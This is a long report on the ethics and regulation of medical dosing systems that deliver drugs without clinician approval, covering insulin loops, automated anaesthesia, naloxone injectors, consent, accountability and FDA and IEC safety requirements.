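# Ethical and legal standards for drug-delivery systems that set doses without a clinician

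## What a dosing system does and where the clinician drops out

Some medical devices measure a patient's state, work out how much of a drug the patient needs and deliver it without a doctor or nurse approving the dose. People with diabetes wear such systems at home to deliver insulin. Hospitals in Japan use one that controls the doses of three anaesthetic drugs during surgery, and researchers have tried others for sedation and blood pressure. In this report, "dosing system" means the whole device, including the sensor, software and pump. To judge whether a dosing system may act alone, regulators, hospital committees and patients first need to know which decisions it automates and which a person still makes.

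### One dose, from reading to reading

A person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin, is asleep at two in the morning. A sensor under the skin measures glucose at 170 mg/dL, up from 160 a few minutes earlier, and sends the reading by radio to the controller, the software that turns sensor readings into dose commands. The controller may run on a phone or inside the pump. It has a target, say 110 mg/dL. It projects where glucose is heading and allows for active insulin, which the pump has already delivered but which has not yet had its full effect. Insulin under the skin acts for hours, so a controller that used only the latest reading would keep adding doses before earlier ones had taken full effect, and could drive glucose dangerously low. The controller then commands a fraction of a unit, and the pump pushes it through a thin tube into the tissue. Over the next hour or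 two, glucose levels off, or it keeps rising because the tube has kinked. Either way, the controller uses the new readings in its next calculation. A doctor chose the insulin and agreed on the settings months ago, but nobody approved this dose.

The system is a closed loop because it uses a measured effect of the drug to set the next dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls it a "physiologic closed-loop controlled" device. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists the components as sensors, control algorithms and actuators, which are the parts that deliver the drug, such as pumps. The patient is in effect also part of the loop, and the least predictable part. A dose that suits one person can be too much for another, and the same person's response changes with illness, other drugs and the time of day.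 The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to account for this variation, and for the delay before the drug acts, in their risk analysis.

The arithmetic inside a controller can be very simple. Baykuziyev, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, describe a system from 1977 that treated malignant hypertension, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, with nitroprusside, a drug that widens the blood vessels. Every two seconds an 8-bit microprocessor took in the mean blood pressure and set the infusion rate R by the rule

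R = K1 + K2 × e

Here e is the gap between the actual and the desired pressure, and K2 is a constant. The researchers found by experiment that a value of five worked for K2. The second term therefore responds to the current error. K1 is the rate that holds the pressure steady once it has reached the desired value. The operators entered a rough guess for K1, and the program then raised it after each reading that was too high and lowered it after each that was too low, until the rate settled at what that patient needed. Controllers of this type are still in use. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled six trials of automatically delivered blood-pressure drugs, four of which used such controllers.

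An ordinary infusion pump gets no feedback from the patient. Someone programs a rate, and the pump delivers it whatever happens to the patient. Such a machine may well have an internal feedback loop, which *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes from a physiological loop that regulates a variable in the patient's body. For example, a ventilator that holds the oxygen fraction at the clinician's setting is regulating itself.

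Software that only recommends a dose differs in another way, since a person can decline. A single product can both set and recommend doses. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* describes an older insulin system, the MiniMed 670G, that adjusted the background flow of insulin by itself but, when glucose reached 150 mg/dL, could only recommend an extra correction dose, which the user had to approve. Software can also take over the clinician's job of adjusting the dose without being a dosing system, because it delivers nothing. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* mentions a randomised trial of one such product, a voice assistant that managed the daily background insulin of adults with type 2 diabetes.

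### Six decisions a clinician may give up

"Setting the dose" includes choosing the drug, choosing the target, setting limits, approving each dose, monitoring, and stopping the system. A clinician can hand over one of these tasks and keep the rest.

People still choose the drug in nearly every case. The Japanese anaesthesia software is approved to control only a sedative (propofol), an opioid painkiller (remifentanil) and a muscle relaxant (rocuronium). *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy* describes an experimental system, tested in dogs, that goes a little further. Its controller starts a second drug, vasopressin, once the infusion of the first passes a set rate. The researchers wrote that rule in advance, but no one at the bedside decides when an animal should get the second drug.

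The target is the value or range that the controller tries to hold. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* includes it in its definition of automation: a machine that alters its own function without direct input to pursue an objective the user has defined. This definition fits some products better than others. The 670G had a target of 120 mg/dL in its standard mode and 150 during exercise. In a small trial of a newer algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, users could set the target as low as 90, and Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that most stayed at 100 while a few chose a higher target. A patient who can change the target makes a decision that many people would assume belongs to the doctor.

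Dose limits come from the manufacturer, from settings the clinician or user enters, or from both. The Japanese software, for instance, keeps each drug within the dosage range the regulator had already approved.

A closed loop removes the clinician's approval of each dose. Watching the system and stopping it are separate tasks, and they matter because a wrong reading can lead the controller to set a wrong dose. Baykuziyev and colleagues give the example of a clot in the line that measures arterial pressure, which produces a falsely low reading. A controller that adjusts anaesthetic gas by blood pressure would then cut the gas for a patient whose pressure was fine. Someone who is watching may notice the error. The device may also detect the fault itself and switch to a fallback mode, in which normal automatic control stops.

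Insulin systems are either hybrid closed loops, which require the user to announce meals or exercise, or fully closed loops, which do not. With a hybrid system for a small child, a carer gives the mealtime insulin and the algorithm works alone the rest of the time, as NIHR Cambridge BRC's *Artificial pancreas proves 'life-changing' for very young children with type 1 diabetes* (2022) explains. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, summarises a consensus roadmap, published in October 2026, under which a fully closed system must perform without *mandatory* meal or activity announcements, though the user may still make them. If the user does not announce a meal, the controller detects it only when glucose rises, so the insulin lags behind the food.

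| Decision | Hybrid insulin loop | Fully closed insulin loop | Closed-loop anaesthesia | Closed-loop blood-pressure control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the drug | Clinician | Clinician | Anaesthetist, from the drugs the software supports | Clinician |
| Choosing the target | User or clinician, within the manufacturer's range; manufacturer in some models | User or clinician, within the manufacturer's range | Anaesthetist or manufacturer | Clinician, or the protocol in a trial |
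| Setting limits | Manufacturer, plus clinician's or user's settings | Manufacturer, plus clinician's or user's settings | Manufacturer, within approved drug doses | Manufacturer or trial protocol |
| Approving each dose | Nobody for background insulin; user or carer at meals | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Watching | User or carer, helped by alarms | User or carer, helped by alarms | Anaesthetist | Anaesthetist or intensive-care staff |
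| Stopping | User or carer; device on a fault | User or carer; device on a fault | Anaesthetist | Clinician; device under preset rules |

The two insulin columns differ mainly in who approves the mealtime dose. The hospital columns differ from the insulin columns in the last two rows, where a trained professional is responsible for monitoring and stopping the dosing.

### Who is there when nobody approves the dose

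"No clinician in the loop" can describe very different arrangements. In diabetes, the patient usually supervises. CamAPS Liberty is a fully closed mode inside a phone app from the Cambridge company CamDiab, and the user turns it on in the settings menu. According to *CamAPS Liberty*, a product page from mylife Diabetes Care, which sells the system, the app shows a training video at the first activation. Relatives can follow along remotely. Clinicians can read the data through an online service or a two-week summary, though a doctor who relies on the summary is reviewing doses up to two weeks old.

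In the operating theatre a clinician is present but may have other things to do. PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022), the Japanese regulator's review of the anaesthesia software, requires an anaesthesiologist to monitor the patient throughout. If the automatic mode cannot manage the patient's condition, the anaesthesiologist must stop it at once and run the pumps by hand. The software uses the bispectral index, a score computed from brain waves that runs from 100 (fully awake) to 0 (no activity), and a count of muscle twitches after four electrical pulses to a nerve. The anaesthesiologist has more information than the software because they can observe the whole patient.

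The clinician's supervision also has gaps. In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) give one reason for automating the response to low blood pressure: pressure often falls at the start of an anaesthetic, when the doctor needs both hands to ventilate the patient. Their system injected 100 micrograms of phenylephrine, which narrows the blood vessels, whenever mean pressure fell below 65 mmHg, and handed control back to the anaesthetist after five such doses in a row. It was therefore most active when the anaesthetist was least able to supervise it. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* lists as a benefit of closed loops that one anaesthetist could oversee several operations from a control room, where they would be "present" in a much looser sense.

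Sometimes nobody is watching the insulin pump. A user who is asleep at night is officially supervising it, but in practice supervision depends on the alarms waking someone. This can go on for longer than a night. *CamAPS Liberty* (Hillis, 2026), an explainer for the charity Breakthrough T1D, describes the feature as temporary relief for periods when life feels overwhelming, but notes that it has no built-in time limit, so a user can leave it on permanently. Hillis advises discussing this with the diabetes team.

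### Why a single level of automation misleads

Engineers often grade automation on a scale. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes one, adapted from self-driving vehicles, with six levels: no autonomy (0), robot assistance (1), task-level autonomy (2), supervised autonomy (3), high-level autonomy (4) and full autonomy (5). *Surgery 4.0* puts laser eye surgery at level 4 because the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the laser then carries out a programmed sequence under supervision. Only level 5 has no human in the loop.

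Dosing systems fit this scale badly. A single hybrid insulin loop would score high for its background doses and low for its mealtime doses. Closed-loop anaesthesia and an overnight insulin loop might both score 3 or 4, because in each the software calculates and delivers the dose while a human nominally supervises, even though the anaesthesia is supervised by a specialist at the bedside and the insulin loop by the sleeping patient. The score also leaves out who chose the target.

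IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical electrical equipment, avoids some of this by grading four functions separately: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. Under that scheme, the insulin loop and the anaesthesia software match on the first three functions and differ on monitoring, so the disagreement about them should focus on monitoring. But the scheme has no separate place for the target or the limits, so a committee would do better to fill in a table like the one above for the product it is reviewing.

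Two other kinds of label can be confusing. The October 2026 roadmap sorts fully closed insulin systems into classes by the share of time that glucose stays in the tight range of 70 to 140 mg/dL: more than 50% for Class 3, 70% for Class 2 and 90% for Class 1. A Class 1 system controls glucose better than a Class 3 system, but it is no more autonomous. Product names are even less precise. The maker of the Japanese software applied to sell it as software for "Robotic Anesthesia", and the reviewing subcommittee had the name changed to "Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia".

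### Systems in use, in trials and withdrawn in late 2026

Hybrid insulin loops are now ordinary diabetes care. *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues, 2026) dates automated insulin delivery from 2016 and notes that current systems still rely on carbohydrate counting for the best results. CamAPS Liberty is the only one on the market that does not. CamDiab announced its European approval on 8 January 2026, and mylife Diabetes Care (2026) introduced the product on 10 March. Almost 1,200 selected users tried it from May, through beta testing, early access and limited launches in Italy, Spain and France. On 1 September mylife Diabetes Care launched it commercially in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and it scheduled New Zealand and Australia for later that month. The company does not intend it for pregnancy or for children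 under 13. Rivals are still in development. They include Vivera, which has so far had a feasibility trial in 24 adults, and Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Full Report* (2026) lists others from the manufacturer Insulet and the University of Virginia.

In anaesthesia, Nihon Kohden has sold the Japanese system since July 2023, according to AMED, the government agency that funded its development. Elsewhere the work is mostly research. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (Hureau, Caillau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Lille that tested automatic painkiller dosing on 52 adults having burn surgery. Blood-pressure loops are less developed, and the six trials that Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues pooled enrolled 215 patients in total. The manufacturer of Sedasys, a sedation system that the FDA approved for use without an anaesthetist, stopped selling it in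 2016.

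## Deciding whether a dosing decision may ethically be delegated

An ethics committee can consider its questions about a dosing system in order and stop if an early answer rules the system out. If patients would do worse with the system than without it, the committee doesn't need to ask whether they consent. If they would do better, it still has to determine who chooses the treatment target, what patients have agreed to, what using the device requires of them, which patients it works poorly for, and who is responsible for a wrong dose.

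Much of the published ethics concerns insulin. *A critical review and analysis of ethical issues* (Quintal, Messier and colleagues, 2018) uses a common bioethics framework to analyse clinical, psychosocial and technical issues found in the literature on the artificial pancreas, an older name for automated insulin delivery. It identifies five areas of concern: data security, insurance coverage, fair selection of patients, coaching that keeps expectations realistic, and identity, since the equipment makes diabetes more visible to others. *Les défis éthiques des systèmes automatisés d’administration d’insuline* (Riveline, El Khoury and Fagherazzi, 2026) covers similar ground and describes diabetes care as now a three-way relationship between patient, doctor and technology.

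### Would the patient do better without it?

A committee deciding whether to delegate dosing should compare the machine with the care patients actually get. People who dose insulin by hand forget some doses, guess others, and cannot adjust them while asleep. A nurse with several patients adjusts an infusion when there is time, and less well at the end of a long shift. According to type1better's *An artificial pancreas*, only 21% to 30% of adults with type 1 diabetes reach the recommended level of glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood glucose over the past few months, even though many now use pumps and sensors. *Artificial pancreas treatment for outpatients with type 1 diabetes*, a 2018 meta-analysis, found that automated delivery increased the time people spent near normal glucose and reduced the time they spent too high or too low, including when they used it unsupervised. If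 that is right, refusing to delegate also harms patients, and nobody will report that harm as an incident.

The trouble with this argument is that almost any controller could improve on poor care. A hospital with exhausted night staff could show such an improvement and then use it to justify leaving the staffing as it is. So the committee should also ask what the hospital could achieve by spending the same money on another nurse. A tired nurse makes a mistake with one patient, but Hesketh (2021) points out in *Trusted autonomous systems in healthcare* that an error in an algorithm may be hard to spot and can repeat itself at scale.

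The committee should also compare the machine with a more cautious version of the same machine. Implanted defibrillators detect dangerous heart rhythms and treat them without anyone's approval. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi et al., 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors programmed some of these devices to wait longer before treating, or to treat only at higher heart rates. The share of patients who received inappropriate treatment fell from 20% to about 4%, and the higher-rate setting also lowered the death rate. Patients with the older settings may well have been better off than patients with no defibrillator, but those settings still harmed some of them for no benefit.

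### Who should choose the target?

Anyone who sets a controller's target decides how much of one harm to accept in exchange for less of another. High glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. Low glucose (hypoglycaemia) can cause confusion, a seizure or unconsciousness within the hour. Lowering the target from 120 to 100 mg/dL reduces the long-term damage, but readings scatter around any target, so more of them will come close to the dangerous low end. Clinical trials can estimate both risks, but their results can't determine how to weigh them. A lorry driver who lives alone and no longer feels the warning signs of hypoglycaemia has good reason to want a higher target than a healthy 25-year-old, who has decades in which to develop kidney disease.

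The best argument for letting patients choose is that they suffer both harms and know their own lives. The strongest objections are that people misjudge risks they have not yet experienced, and that the manufacturer has tested the controller only over a certain range. The manufacturer should therefore set the outer limits, because it knows where the controller stops being safe. Within those limits, the choice depends mostly on what the patient values, so the patient should make it with a doctor's advice. The Vivera trial offers a little evidence that people given this choice do not rush to choose the lowest setting. Under anaesthesia the patient cannot adjust anything, so the anaesthetist has to choose, though the patient can say beforehand what matters most to them.

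In some software the value judgement is harder to find. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) discusses AI Clinician, an advisory program for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program assigns each patient to one of 750 states using 48 variables, then recommends the amounts of fluid and blood-pressure drugs that it predicts will move the patient towards higher-scoring states. The developers intended to cure the patient, and the scores stand in for that intention. Burton and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify the "semantic gap". For example, the program works only from the electronic record, so it may recommend more fluid even when any doctor at the bedside could see that the patient was waterlogged. A committee reviewing such a system should ask for the scoring rule as well as the target, because the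 scoring rule contains the developers' ranking of outcomes.

### Can one consent cover thousands of doses?

In *I spend more time on the ecosystem than on the disease* (Hansen and Langstrup, 2024), a Danish user of an insulin loop says his sensor takes 300 measurements a day. If the controller recalculates the dose after each one, it makes about 110,000 dosing decisions a year, none of which the user agreed to individually.

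Dosing without the patient's approval of each dose need not be a problem. People often consent to treatment whose details they cannot foresee, and someone with an implanted defibrillator has agreed in advance to shocks that will come without warning. Asking for approval every five minutes would also remove most of the benefit of automation, especially at night. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, which Hansen and Langstrup quote, state that human intervention in every decision cycle is often "neither possible nor desirable".

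The objection is that consent depends on understanding, and what the patient understood may change. The patient may become pregnant or develop kidney disease, or a software update may replace the algorithm. The patient's consent is better understood as agreement to a way of dosing within stated bounds. It then covers each dose within those bounds, and the clinic has to ask again when the bounds, the algorithm or the patient's condition changes in a way that affects the risk. Some researchers already ask for consent repeatedly. In *Acceptability and usability of a respiratory biosensor for drug overdose detection* (Hnízdilová, Radley and colleagues, 2026), people in Dundee who use drugs wore a breathing sensor for four weeks, and staff confirmed their consent again at each weekly visit.

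For consent of this kind to mean anything, the patient needs to know at least:

- what the device measures, what it aims for and the most it can deliver
- what it does when a sensor fails
- the situations in which it is known to dose badly
- who can see the data
- who, if anyone, is watching
- how to go back to manual treatment, and what happens if the company stops supporting the product

Trial reports give committees little help here. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed clinical studies of closed-loop devices for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Most of the devices were implants that stimulate the brain or a nerve when they detect an event such as the start of a seizure. The team searched four databases in November 2023 and left ethical terms out of the search to avoid favouring papers that discussed ethics. Of 662 papers found,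 66 were included in the review, and one of these contained a dedicated assessment of ethics. Most of the studies reported obtaining consent, but only five looked at how patients had reached their decision. In one of those five, the discussions before surgery lasted ten months. These counts cover only what researchers wrote down, and a paper with a tight word limit may omit a discussion that an ethics board heard. The devices also deliver electricity, not drugs. Even so, if so little is reported for brain implants, a committee should ask a manufacturer directly how it tested what patients understood.

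In a survey by Taleb, Quintal and colleagues about the artificial pancreas, 88% of respondents wanted the option of ignoring or modifying the algorithm's instructions, though only 18% were anxious about letting it control their glucose. A right to refuse automated dosing requires more than an off switch, because someone with type 1 diabetes who stops the pump and does nothing else will become seriously ill. Patients also need insulin pens, up-to-date knowledge of what to inject, and a clinic willing to treat them that way. The right includes refusing for reasons a doctor finds odd. One patient in the studies that Haag and colleagues reviewed chose to leave a tremor implant off because using it would have meant more operations to replace the battery.

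### Overdose devices and people who cannot answer

Some patients can neither accept nor refuse a dose at the time it is given. A patient who will be anaesthetised can decide beforehand, and a parent can decide for a small child. When an unconscious patient arrives in intensive care and nobody knows their wishes, doctors act in the patient's interest. A well-tested controller can be part of that care, but an experimental one is much harder to justify. The problem is most acute for devices that inject naloxone, which reverses the effect of opioids on breathing, because the person who needs it is usually unconscious.

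The case for automating naloxone dosing is strong. Chan, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop wearable naloxone injector system*, cite a finding that up to 51.8% of people who die of an overdose are alone at the time. Without an automated device, they would get no care. Roth, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Shoulder-Mounted Wearable Sensor Prototype Designed to Detect Opioid-Related Overdose*, write that once oxygen runs low, there are less than five minutes to prevent brain damage or death.

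Chan and colleagues built a device that sticks to the abdomen. Two motion sensors about 3 cm apart detect breathing movements. Every five seconds, the software adds up the movement on each of six axes. If all six totals stay below a threshold for three periods in a row, a small motor presses the button of a commercial injector, which delivers 1.2 mg of naloxone under the skin. The researchers call it a closed loop, but it gives a single dose and does not use the patient's response to set another.

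They tested sensing and injection separately. At a supervised injection site in Vancouver, 25 people wore only the sensor, for up to five minutes after injecting opioids. Two of them briefly stopped breathing, and nobody overdosed. Twenty healthy volunteers then wore the full device and held their breath for 15 seconds. In the first two, the needle did not reliably deliver the full dose. In the other 18, the injector fired after 19 seconds on average and naloxone reached the blood, although three people needed two to six attempts because they moved. The volunteers were sitting still under an anaesthetist's supervision. The injector also takes nine minutes to empty, longer than the window that Roth and colleagues give, so a usable version would have to work faster.

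Other devices are further from use.

| Device | What triggers it | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable injector | No movement or breathing for 15 seconds | Sensor: 25 people injecting opioids. Injector: 20 healthy volunteers |
| iSOS implant | Breathing, heart rate, temperature and blood oxygen together | Pigs |
| Naloximeter implant | Falling oxygen in nearby tissue | Animals |
| Microneedle patch | Fentanyl itself | Mice |

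HealthDay reports that the iSOS implant revived 24 of 25 overdosed pigs. Its developer told ASME that the most important next step was to find out whether the results carry over to people. *An autonomous implantable device for the prevention of death from opioid overdose* describes the Naloximeter, which would also alert emergency services. Dickens (2026) says in *A small patch could save lives from fentanyl overdoses* that the patch is at least four years from human use. In reported tests, none of the four has yet reversed an overdose in a person.

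The main worry about automatic injection is a false alarm. Naloxone given to someone who depends on opioids but has not overdosed can bring on severe withdrawal, with pain, agitation and vomiting. Roth and colleagues had 23 people in New Jersey who inject drugs try a shoulder sensor for a week and interviewed 16 of them, 15 of whom had overdosed before. As a group they preferred a device that calls for help to one that injects. One said the machine "doesn't know for sure", but another disagreed, saying "being sick's my last worry". Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable survey, in which 76% of 97 adults with a history of opioid use were willing to wear a device that detects and reverses an overdose. The two findings are compatible, since a person can be willing to wear an injector and still prefer an alarm, and Roth's participants mostly asked to be given the choice.

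An alarm only helps if somebody comes in time. *Overdose Alert and Response Technologies* describes a radar sensor for washrooms that texts a designated responder when it detects stillness. This works well in a staffed building but badly in a flat with nobody nearby. Automatic naloxone injection is also limited, because dealers increasingly mix fentanyl with veterinary sedatives such as medetomidine, which naloxone does not reverse. The wearer could still not be breathing after a correct injection, so the device should also call for help.

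How long the device waits before injecting is another value judgement. Chan and colleagues used 15 seconds so that volunteers would not have to hold their breath for longer. They suggest 30 seconds for real use, because several people in their earlier work stopped breathing for about ten seconds without overdosing. A longer wait spares some people an unnecessary withdrawal but leaves others without oxygen for longer. The people who will wear the device should have a say in how long it waits.

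The wearer has to consent in advance. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper on prescribing opioids to people with addiction, draws on earlier work to argue that doctors should take consent when the person is neither severely intoxicated nor in severe withdrawal. A wearer who agrees at such a time has made what philosophers call a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. The iSOS implant still lets the wearer cancel a dose. It buzzes and sends a phone alert, then injects within about ten seconds unless the wearer cancels (Harvard, 2024). Silence therefore counts as agreement. That seems acceptable here, because a wearer who can press "cancel" is conscious and probably does not need the drug yet, so honouring the refusal carries little risk. The sensor should keep running afterwards, since the same person may stop breathing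 two minutes later.

Consent must also be given freely. *A protocol for the evaluation of the PneumoWave biosensor*, for a study in supported accommodation, treats consent as ongoing and lets residents withdraw without penalty. It also allows hostel staff to take consent, and a resident may find it hard to refuse the people who run the building. If a court, clinic or landlord made an injector a condition of release, treatment or housing, the wearer's signature would be very weak evidence of free consent. On present evidence, a committee could approve careful trials of these devices in adults who volunteer, but not routine use.

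### Upkeep, dependence and privacy

Hansen and Langstrup interviewed three Danes who had built their own insulin loops, three times each, and asked them to keep photo diaries. The users had handed over the dosing but had to keep the sensor, phone, pump and radio links working together, some of them within a certain distance of each other. The study's title comes from a remark about how much time the equipment needs, though one user also said he spent much less time on his diabetes than before. Three enthusiasts with home-made systems are not typical patients, and commercial products have fewer parts to look after. But anyone who has to charge, replace and reconnect a device that doses them probably takes on a lighter version of the same work.

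A person with type 1 diabetes already depends on insulin, but automated dosing adds dependence on a phone, a supplier and a working sensor. Patients also gradually lose practice at dosing by hand, and one who has not worked out a mealtime dose for three years may get it wrong on the day the pump fails. Clinics can reduce this risk by having patients practise manual dosing periodically.

Manufacturers will want a dosing system to keep as many records as possible because they help find faults, but those records can also harm the patient. An overdose sensor, for example, holds a record of illegal drug use. Roth's participants worried about the police, and one described feeling uncomfortable when dealers noticed the device. Only six of the 66 studies that Haag and colleagues reviewed dealt specifically with patient privacy. According to one of the six, an implant that processes everything internally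 exposes less data, but also records less and has less computing power. For most dosing systems, a reasonable compromise is to process data on the device where possible, send the manufacturer what it needs to detect faults, and ask the patient for separate consent to any other use.

### Who gets it, and does it work equally well for them?

Quintal, Messier and colleagues (2020) noted in *A qualitative study exploring the expectations of people* that Canadians could get the MiniMed 670G in 2020 only by paying for it themselves or through some private insurers. The design of an overdose sensor can exclude people even when its price is modest. Roth and colleagues describe a fingertip monitor that costs about $250, with a $90 sensor that lasts less than four days. It also needs a base station and a smartphone, and 57% of the participants in their study were homeless.

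Approving an expensive device is justifiable because withholding a good treatment until everyone can have it helps nobody. But that reasoning does not support a clinic offering the device only to patients who seem organised or good with technology, since they may already have the best control and the least to gain. In a 2018 review, Quintal therefore calls for selection criteria that ensure equitable access, and argues that public and private coverage could be warranted.

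A device can also work less well for some of the people it reaches. Chan and colleagues found that their breathing measurements matched those from a reference belt slightly less closely in people with a body mass index of 25 or more, and did not differ significantly between men and women in this respect. But only three of the 25 opioid users were women and 19 were white, so the study could easily have missed an important difference. Their sensor measures movement, while the shoulder sensor that Roth and colleagues tested shines light through the skin. Optical oxygen readings can be falsely high in people with darker skin, which would make an overdose device respond late or not at all.

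A device can be acceptable even if it is more accurate for some groups than for others. If it helps one group a lot and another a little, banning it would harm both. The committee should check whether each group does better with the device than under its existing care, which an average across all patients cannot show. If the manufacturer has data on too few patients in some group to show this, the committee can limit the approval or require more data.

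### Who answers for a dose nobody approved?

Suppose a system passes all these tests and then gives a fatal dose. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody we can fairly blame for what such a machine does, because "no one has enough control over the machine's actions" (quoted in Burton and colleagues). Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons: the programmer could not predict what the weapon would do, the commander did not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

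Burton and colleagues explain this "responsibility gap" by arguing that a person deserves blame only if they had relevant control over the action and understood it and its likely consequences. Automation makes both conditions harder to meet, because the manufacturer is absent when the dose is given and the doctor who is present may not be able to tell why the software chose it. A nominal human check does not fix this if automation bias leads a busy doctor to accept whatever the software recommends.

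The argument is strongest for software that learns from data, the focus of Burton and colleagues. It is much weaker for a controller like the 1977 blood-pressure system, whose one-line rule lets anyone work out the dose afterwards. Even when nobody chose the particular dose, people are responsible for choosing to release the product, buy it, license it and let one anaesthetist watch several patients, because they had full control over those decisions and could have found out about the risks. Burton and colleagues note that negligent ignorance is no excuse, so a manufacturer that never tested its sensor on the patients who would wear it cannot plead that it did not foresee the error.

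Those who argue that there is a responsibility gap can answer that accepting a risk is different from being to blame for a particular death. They can add that when a sensor maker, a software company and a hospital each made one reasonable choice, each can say the others were responsible. Both points are true, but medicine already accepts the first, since a patient can die of a rare reaction to a correctly prescribed drug without anyone being to blame. The second is a reason to assign responsibilities before the device goes into use. The committee should make a named person or organisation responsible for the target, the dose limits, the sensor, the supervision and the decision to keep using the system. AbuBaha and colleagues also call for a way for clinicians to override the device, a complete log, and records that show when and why it acted. The log is needed to work out afterwards whose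 choice failed.

The two conditions for blame also apply to the patient. A sleeping insulin user neither controls the dose nor knows what it is, so they are not to blame if the alarm fails to wake them. The responsibility lies with whoever decided that a sleeping person was an adequate safeguard.

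## Setting the limits within which the system may dose

A committee that lets a system dose without a clinician's approval has accepted that some doses will be wrong. The technical specification must keep those errors small and allow an investigator to find out afterwards what happened.

Two documents cover most of this topic: the FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices and IEC 60601-1-10, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard on developing controllers that regulate a variable in the patient's body. FDA guidance is not binding, and it uses "should" only for recommendations. The standard uses "shall" for what a manufacturer must do to claim compliance. The guidance recommends following the standard or an equivalent method.

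Both are current, but the standard is being revised. The FDA still lists the September 2023 guidance as final but has added a notice that its quality-system regulation changed on 2 February 2026, so manufacturers should check the guidance's references to the old rules against the new ones. IEC (2007) is the first edition of the standard, and IEC (2020) combines it with amendments from 2013 and 2020. The IEC has registered a second edition, and a working group has prepared a draft. A national catalogue has listed IEC (2007) as due for revision since 12 January 2026. A hospital signing a purchase contract now should name the 2020 version in it and agree on what happens when the next version appears.

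### What can go wrong

A hazard analysis lists the ways a device could harm someone and what the manufacturer has done about each. The FDA sorts the causes of harm into those related to the patient, the device and its use.

Patient hazards come from the body's response to the drug. This response varies between people, and disturbances such as a meal, a second drug or a change of position on the operating table can alter it. The IEC notes that a manufacturer can know which disturbances matter but usually cannot predict their size. The FDA therefore asks for the range of each disturbance under normal and worst-case conditions.

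It also asks manufacturers to compare what the device measures with what clinicians check in ordinary care. An anaesthetist who sees low blood pressure considers blood loss, heart rhythm and depth of anaesthesia, while a blood-pressure controller may measure only the pressure. The drug may also have effects that the controller does not measure. Opioids slow breathing, for example, so a controller that adjusts an opioid by signs of pain could hold those signs steady while the patient stops breathing.

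Device hazards include a noisy sensor, a lost radio link, a pump that delivers more or less than commanded, and a cyberattack. Sensors deserve the most attention because many measure a stand-in for the variable that matters. In newborns, a controller that adjusts oxygen relies on a light sensor on the skin, since nobody can sample arterial blood continuously. During surgery, the electric current used to seal blood vessels can disturb the brain-wave signal that guides the anaesthetic. The FDA points out that a sensor accurate enough to use alone may not be accurate enough for a closed loop. A controller may dose on an odd reading that a nurse could check by repeating the measurement.

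Faults can also combine. If the tube from an insulin pump kinks, glucose rises, the controller commands more insulin, and pressure builds behind the kink. If the tube then straightens, the patient may get the held-back insulin all at once. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider such interactions, and to check the recalls and incident reports of any marketed device they use as a component.

Use hazards, which come from how people interact with the device, include automation bias, complacency, losing track of the patient's state and losing the skill to dose by hand. According to the FDA, these errors are not always predictable until people use the device in realistic conditions, so it recommends that clinical studies record what users do when faults occur.

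### Starting and ending automatic control

Automatic control should start only when the controller has enough information about the patient. An insulin controller needs a working sensor and a correct record of recent insulin. Suppose a pump fails, and its user injects 3 units with a pen, then switches automatic mode back on an hour later. If nobody enters the injection, the controller counts no active insulin and may give a full correction dose on top of those 3 units. The FDA recommends that a device returning to automatic mode prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime.

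Ending automatic control is risky because the person taking over may not have been following events. The FDA wants the device to show how much drug it has given, the patient's recent vital signs, why it is stopping and how to fix the problem. The phenylephrine system that hands control back after five doses in a row has a clear exit condition. Because each dose is 100 micrograms, this condition also caps any one run at 500 micrograms.

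Some systems switch between several control algorithms. An anaesthesia system may use one to put the patient to sleep, another to keep them asleep and a third to wake them. The manufacturer should define the conditions for each switch and make sure the switch itself does not cause a jump in the dose. The display should always show which mode is running, since a user who thinks the pump is in manual mode may give a dose that the controller is already giving.

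### Capping the dose

The FDA suggests upper and lower limits on the amount delivered, a limit on the total delivered over time, including drug the body has not yet responded to, and a limit on how fast the dose may change. The starting point for setting these limits is the drug's label, which may give a maximum rate. An example of a lower limit is that a machine that mixes anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in air.

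A worked case shows what a cap can and cannot do. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a particular person's glucose by 40 mg/dL and the target is 110. The person's true glucose is 120, but a faulty sensor reads 270. The controller calculates the correction as

(270 − 110) / 40 = 4 units

The person needed a quarter of a unit of insulin. The calculated drop in glucose from four units is 160 mg/dL, more than their current level of 120 mg/dL. The actual drop would be smaller because the body releases stored glucose as levels fall, but it would still cause severe hypoglycaemia.

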